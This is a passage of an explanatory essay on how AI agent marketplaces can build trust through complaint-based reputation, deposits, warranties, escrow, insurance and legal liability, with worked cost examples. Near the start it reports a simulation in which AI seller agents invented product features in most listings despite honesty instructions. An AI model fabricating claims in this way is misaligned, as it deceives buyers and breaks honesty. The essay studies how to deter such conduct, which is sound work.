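**Marking against later outcomes.** Complaints and disputes provide evidence that doesn't depend on a grader's generosity. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where AI sellers write their own product listings. Even with instructions to be honest, sellers under competitive pressure invented features in 63–80% of listings. The marketplace couldn't check the claims, so it lowered a seller's reputation according to complaints, by

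*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

Here *D* is the seller's complaint rate, and τ is set slightly above the rate at which satisfied customers complain by mistake, to protect honest sellers. The reputation *r* runs from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. Customers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each complaint against them counts for more. Yang and colleagues used a λ of about 3.6, which makes the penalty for the same excess of complaints 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none.

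Sellers made up much less when doing so lost them sales, but only if a short note reminded them to reconsider their behaviour after their reputation fell. Stating the penalty rule in their instructions was not enough. In a real market, the seller's operator would have to add that reminder.

Complaints are weak evidence of the quality of contract reviews, because customers miss most mistakes. If customers notice one wrong review in ten, and 7% of the others complain by mistake, an unreliable seller would draw complaints on about 8% of its contracts and a reliable one on about 7%. A marketplace could get faster evidence by planting reviews it knows to be wrong among those a grader marks, and giving more weight to graders that catch them. If a grader still accepted 96% of correct reviews but only 20% of wrong ones, its approval would be 4.8 times as likely for a correct review as for a wrong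 one, up from 1.3 times. A lawyer would have to prepare the planted reviews, which, like a buyer's secret test contracts, would have to look like ordinary work.

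## Deposits, insurance and liability

A new seller has no complaints or good scores, so a buyer agent needs another reason to believe it. The seller's operator can offer a stake, which is money it loses if someone establishes that its agent broke a promise. The operator can deposit the money in advance or promise to pay it later. Either kind of stake costs a reliable seller less on average, because its agent breaks fewer promises.

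Two articles from 1981 set out the main ideas. Sanford Grossman argued that sellers of good products can afford generous warranties because they seldom have to pay, so buyers should think badly of a seller that offers none. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler pointed out that a seller charging more than its costs already stands to lose future profit if customers catch it cheating. An operator can escape that loss by returning under a new name, but it can't recover a forfeited deposit that way.

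### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose an operator keeps whatever it gains by cheating, even if someone finds out. A deposit then deters cheating if

deposit × chance of detection and payout > gain from cheating.

An unreliable contract reviewer gains $37 by falsely claiming to be right 92% of the time. If there is a 25% chance that the buyer proves the claim false and collects the deposit, the deposit has to be at least $37/0.25 = $148 to remove the expected profit from lying. If an agent could steal a document worth $10,000, with a 50% chance of detection and payout, the deposit would have to be at least $20,000. If buyers also lost half of their disputes, that minimum would double to $40,000.

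Future income can replace part of the deposit. The reviewer with 20 regular customers would lose $15,120 of future orders after a proven theft, so a deposit of $4,880 brings the total at risk to $20,000. A newcomer with no customers must deposit the full $20,000. Even with certain detection, deterring the theft of all 20 customers' $10,000 documents at once would take a deposit of about $200,000 minus the future income the operator would lose.

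An honest seller gets its deposit back but can't use the money in the meantime. If money costs 10% a year, a $20,000 deposit costs $2,000 a year. This adds about $8 to the cost of each review for a seller that does 20 a month, but $83 for one that does two a month, which is nearly all of its $84 profit per review. Hu and Rong list a bias towards wealthy agents among the weaknesses of stakes, and Gatta and colleagues warn that a stake can raise the cost of honest work.

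### When a warranty reveals ability

An honest operator that posts a deposit against lies or theft loses only the use of the money while it is held, unless it is wrongly found guilty. A warranty pays out whenever a review is wrong, even if the operator was honest, so it can separate reliable sellers from unreliable ones even when buyers can't prove that anyone lied.

Suppose a seller promises to pay the buyer $400 for each wrong review, and the buyer detects and collects on a quarter of the wrong reviews. A buyer that believes the seller is reliable will pay $92 for the review plus $8 for the compensation it can expect.

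| | Reliable seller | Unreliable seller posing as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $100 | $100 |
| Average payout | $8 | $45 |
| Left after payouts | $92 | $55 |

An unreliable seller could also earn $55 by admitting it is unreliable, so it no longer gains by pretending otherwise. The warranty distinguishes reliable sellers from unreliable ones whenever the sum promised times the chance of collecting it is at least $100. If buyers caught every mistake, a $100 warranty would be enough.

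At this level, the warranty protects the buyer even if the buyer misjudges the seller. An unreliable seller's work is worth $55 on average and its payouts average $45, which together equal the $100 fee. The warranty also discourages an operator from secretly switching to the cheap model, because the switch saves $6 per review but adds $37 to the average payout.

Whoever judges the claims will sometimes side with a buyer whose review was right. If this happens for a fraction *e* of correct reviews, and buyers collect on a fraction *q* of wrong ones, the warranty *W* has to satisfy

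(*q* − *e*) × *W* ≥ $100.

With *q* at 25% and *e* at 5%, the warranty has to rise from $400 to $500. If the judge upheld complaints about good and bad reviews equally often, no warranty would be large enough. Buyers also have a reason to complain about good work when a successful complaint pays several times the fee.

### Escrow, and who judges the work

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose an Ethereum standard for escrow run by a program on the blockchain. The draft calls the buyer the client and the seller the provider:

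1. The client creates a job and names an evaluator and a deadline. It can name the provider then or later.
2. The two sides agree on a price, and the client pays it into the program.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator does neither by the deadline, the client gets a refund.

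This escrow improves on a plain x402 purchase, in which the buyer pays first, but only the client puts money down. The provider can lose its fee and the cost of its work, so escrow amounts to a warranty for the price of the job. If the evaluator rejects only a quarter of wrong reviews, an unreliable seller posing as reliable can charge about $94 and keep $83 on average, more than the $55 it could earn honestly. Escrow doesn't deter theft either, because a seller that writes a good review and then sells the contract to a competitor still gets paid.

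The draft lets the client act as evaluator. A dishonest client could then read a good review and get the money back by rejecting it or waiting for the deadline. Nobody can appeal, because the draft provides no way to settle disputes.

An outside evaluator may have the opposite bias, because in the draft's sample code it earns its fee only when it accepts the work. The Gujarat experiment paid pollution auditors a flat fee to avoid a similar problem. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, and recommend reputation or staking for high-value jobs. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion forum suggests that evaluators also put down deposits and be assigned partly at random, so that clients can't choose a friendly one. But somebody would then have to decide when an evaluator had judged wrongly.

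A marketplace could add seller deposits to this system. The draft allows optional programs, called hooks, to impose extra conditions at each step. In one example, a provider hired to exchange currencies must hand over the new currency before it can submit the job as finished. A similar hook could make a contract reviewer deposit its $400 warranty.

Forfeiting a deposit works best for breaches that software can detect, such as a missed deadline or a program whose hash differs from the one the seller promised. ERC-8004's validation registry can also record checks by validators who risk their own money and rerun a task, which suits calculations with one right answer. A marketplace would probably need a lawyer to decide whether a summary of indemnification clauses is wrong, and the lawyer's fee could exceed the value of the summary.

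### Warranties and guarantees in human markets

Used cars on eBay are a good test of warranties because buyers bid without having driven the car. Che, Katayama and colleagues (2020), in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, collected data on 9,005 auctions from 2014 to 2016 and another 1,439 from 2018. They compared listings with and without a warranty from the same seller, for cars with the same body type and a similar starting price.

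Cars with a warranty sold for significantly more. This premium was larger for private sellers than for professional dealers, and for private sellers it shrank by 0.15 percentage points with each 1% rise in their feedback score. Experienced buyers also paid a smaller premium. So a warranty was worth most to sellers with little reputation, and most agents in today's registries have little reputation.

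Buyers would pay something for a promise of repairs on any car, so higher prices don't prove that the warranties revealed better cars. The effect of warranties on price also varies between markets. Che and colleagues cite an earlier study of comic books on eBay that found no significant effect.

A guarantee from the marketplace works differently, because it covers good and bad sellers alike. *Can Warranties Substitute for Reputations?* (Roberts, 2011) studied an online market for tractors that introduced a money-back guarantee. The guarantee did not replace sellers' reputations in determining the price or the chance of a sale. Roberts thinks one likely reason is that buyers were slow to respond to it.

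Such guarantees can still improve the quality of sellers in a market. *Reputation and Regulations* found that after eBay added buyer protection, sellers' quality rose and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. The price premium for sellers with eBay's reputation badge fell, presumably because protected buyers needed the badge less.

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports the closest test of a deposit behind an advertisement, an online experiment with 250 people and 5,208 rounds of sales. Sellers could put money in escrow behind their claims, and buyers who felt misled could challenge them. The estimated effect of this "truth warrant" on sales was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for a reputation score. Products with a warrant also made their first sale sooner, by nearly half the length of the experiment. Sellers were penalised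 for false claims, and honest sellers' profits did not fall. However, a registry of contract reviewers would have to find out which claims were false, which experimenters already know.

### Insurance for agents

Mistakes in a contract may take years to surface, so a warranty deposit would have to stay locked up for a long time. A contract reviewer that took 20 orders a month and deposited $400 per order, with each deposit held for two years, would have $192,000 locked up. If it were reliable, its payouts over those two years would average only $3,840. An insurer that covers many sellers needs to hold far less money per seller, as long as the sellers don't all fail together.

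Ordinary business policies may already cover some agents by accident. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a study by AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. The study found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies not designed for them. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policies neither include nor exclude the risk. AIUC sells specialised cover, so it benefits from publicising the problem.

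Insurers are now deciding what those policies should cover. A standard general liability form from January 2026 lets them exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes insurers narrowing cover in several other kinds of policy, so a business may have no single policy that covers everything. Cyber insurers, by contrast, are mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But cyber policies are usually written for security breaches, and a seller agent's misreading of a contract isn't one. Even a policy that mentions AI can pay much less than its headline limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of $5 million in cover that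 might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

Specialist policies fit the contract reviewer better. Armilla AI (2026), which sells insurance backed by the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million in cover per organisation. Its policy covers other parties' financial losses from inaccurate output, claims over an agent's incorrect decisions, and leaks without a break-in. It won't insure medical diagnosis or mental health applications, according to AgentInsured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*. With the insurer Chaucer, Armilla also sells a package with rules agreed in advance about which policy pays for which loss.

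Cowbell will start selling AI liability insurance to smaller US businesses on 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy pays after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, exposing data or producing inaccurate output. It can cover an operator's own costs, including lost payments and runaway usage charges. The announced examples of third-party claims include discrimination, copyright infringement, injury and property damage. They do not include a client's purely financial loss from a wrong contract review, so an operator would need to check the full policy before advertising it to buyers.

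Companies can also use AIUC's certificate to get insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says it was the first company to get a policy this way, after 5,835 technical tests across 14 categories of risk. The policy covers risks such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

Few prices for this insurance are public. AgentInsured puts the minimum for $5 million of cover at $15,000 to $45,000 a year, but calls this an observation about an emerging market. A seller with 20 orders a month at $92 takes in about $22,000 a year, so even a $15,000 policy would cost about two-thirds of its revenue.

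### What an insurance policy tells a buyer

Insurance can destroy the signal in a warranty if the insurer can't tell good agents from bad ones. Suppose an insurer takes over the $400 warranty for both types of contract reviewer. It expects to pay out $8 per review for reliable sellers and $45 for unreliable ones, so it charges everyone the average, $26.50. Both types can then offer the warranty for a $100 fee and keep $73.50 after the premium, the same amount they would get in a market with no signals.

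If the insurer tests each agent and charges reliable sellers $8 and unreliable ones $45, buyers can again use the warranty to tell them apart. The buyer should therefore care more about the premium than about whether the seller has a policy. Insurance Thought Leadership explains that insurers price standard technology policies by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without evaluating how the AI model behaves. Such a policy costs reliable and unreliable sellers nearly the same, so having one does little to show that a seller is reliable.

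Armilla and AIUC test agents, but setting accurate insurance prices is difficult. Claims Journal notes that there is little historical data on losses caused by AI, and Insurance Thought Leadership points out that a measured error rate changes with the test, the evaluator and the version of the model. Still, insurers have a better reason than credit rating agencies to be accurate, because they pay the claims when they underestimate a risk.

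Insurance can also make operators careless. An operator with full cover can switch to the cheap model, save $6 per review and leave the insurer to pay the extra $37. If the operator has to pay the first $65 of each claim, the switch costs it about as much as it saves (0.37 × 0.25 × $65 ≈ $6). Insurers can also monitor the agents they cover. The start-up Harbor plans to watch every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

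Some insurance makes people more careful. A post by LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of fire insurance. Homeowners spend too little on fire safety because some of the benefit goes to their neighbours. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from all of that protection, so it has more reason to pay for it or require it. Similarly, an insurer of many contract reviewers might pay for tests against planted instructions, which no small seller could afford alone.

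### When many agents fail together

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million claim. If they fail independently, the insurer pays about $10 million a year on average, and more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance per year that a flaw in it makes all of them fail. The average is still $10 million a year, but when the flaw appears, claims total $1 billion. The insurer may not be able to pay, which would leave buyers without cover when most of them need it.

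AIUC's report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warns that dependence on a few model providers could cause such linked losses. It argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but that the worst catastrophes may need government support or a fund shared by model developers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on the US law for nuclear accidents. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for losses that one model causes at many organisations. A buyer agent that relies on a seller's insurance should check for such an exclusion.

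### What legal liability adds

A deposit large enough to deter theft may be too small to compensate the victim. The $20,000 deposit stops an operator from stealing a document it could sell for $10,000. But if an accidental leak does $50,000 of damage, the client is still $30,000 short.

The operator also has too little reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a security measure costs $30 per job and prevents a leak that would otherwise happen once in every thousand jobs. Each leak costs clients $50,000, or $50 per job on average, so the measure is worth buying. But an operator that can lose only its $20,000 deposit expects to lose $20 per job without the measure, so it saves money by not buying it.

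Legal liability helps by letting the client claim on the operator's other assets. This works only if the operator has other assets and a court can reach the operator. An operator can run its agent through a company that owns almost nothing, and a $50,000 judgment against a company with $5,000 is worth at most $5,000. Many countries address this problem among drivers by requiring liability insurance. A marketplace could require its sellers to carry insurance too, though this might exclude small ones.

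Much of the relevant law is older than AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A buyer can therefore sue the operator of a seller's agent for breaking a promise the agent made. But software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer has paid. Such a limit would leave the buyer of a $92 review with little more protection than escrow provides.

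Courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Rosanes also mentions a larger case in which a solar company is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in Google's AI search summaries.

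When an agent causes harm, the business that runs it may blame the model's developer, and the developer may blame the business for setting the agent up badly or giving it too much access. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to hold developers responsible because it treats software as a product. But only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. A company that lost money because an agent made a mistake reviewing a contract would still have to rely on its own contract with the agent's seller or on national negligence law.
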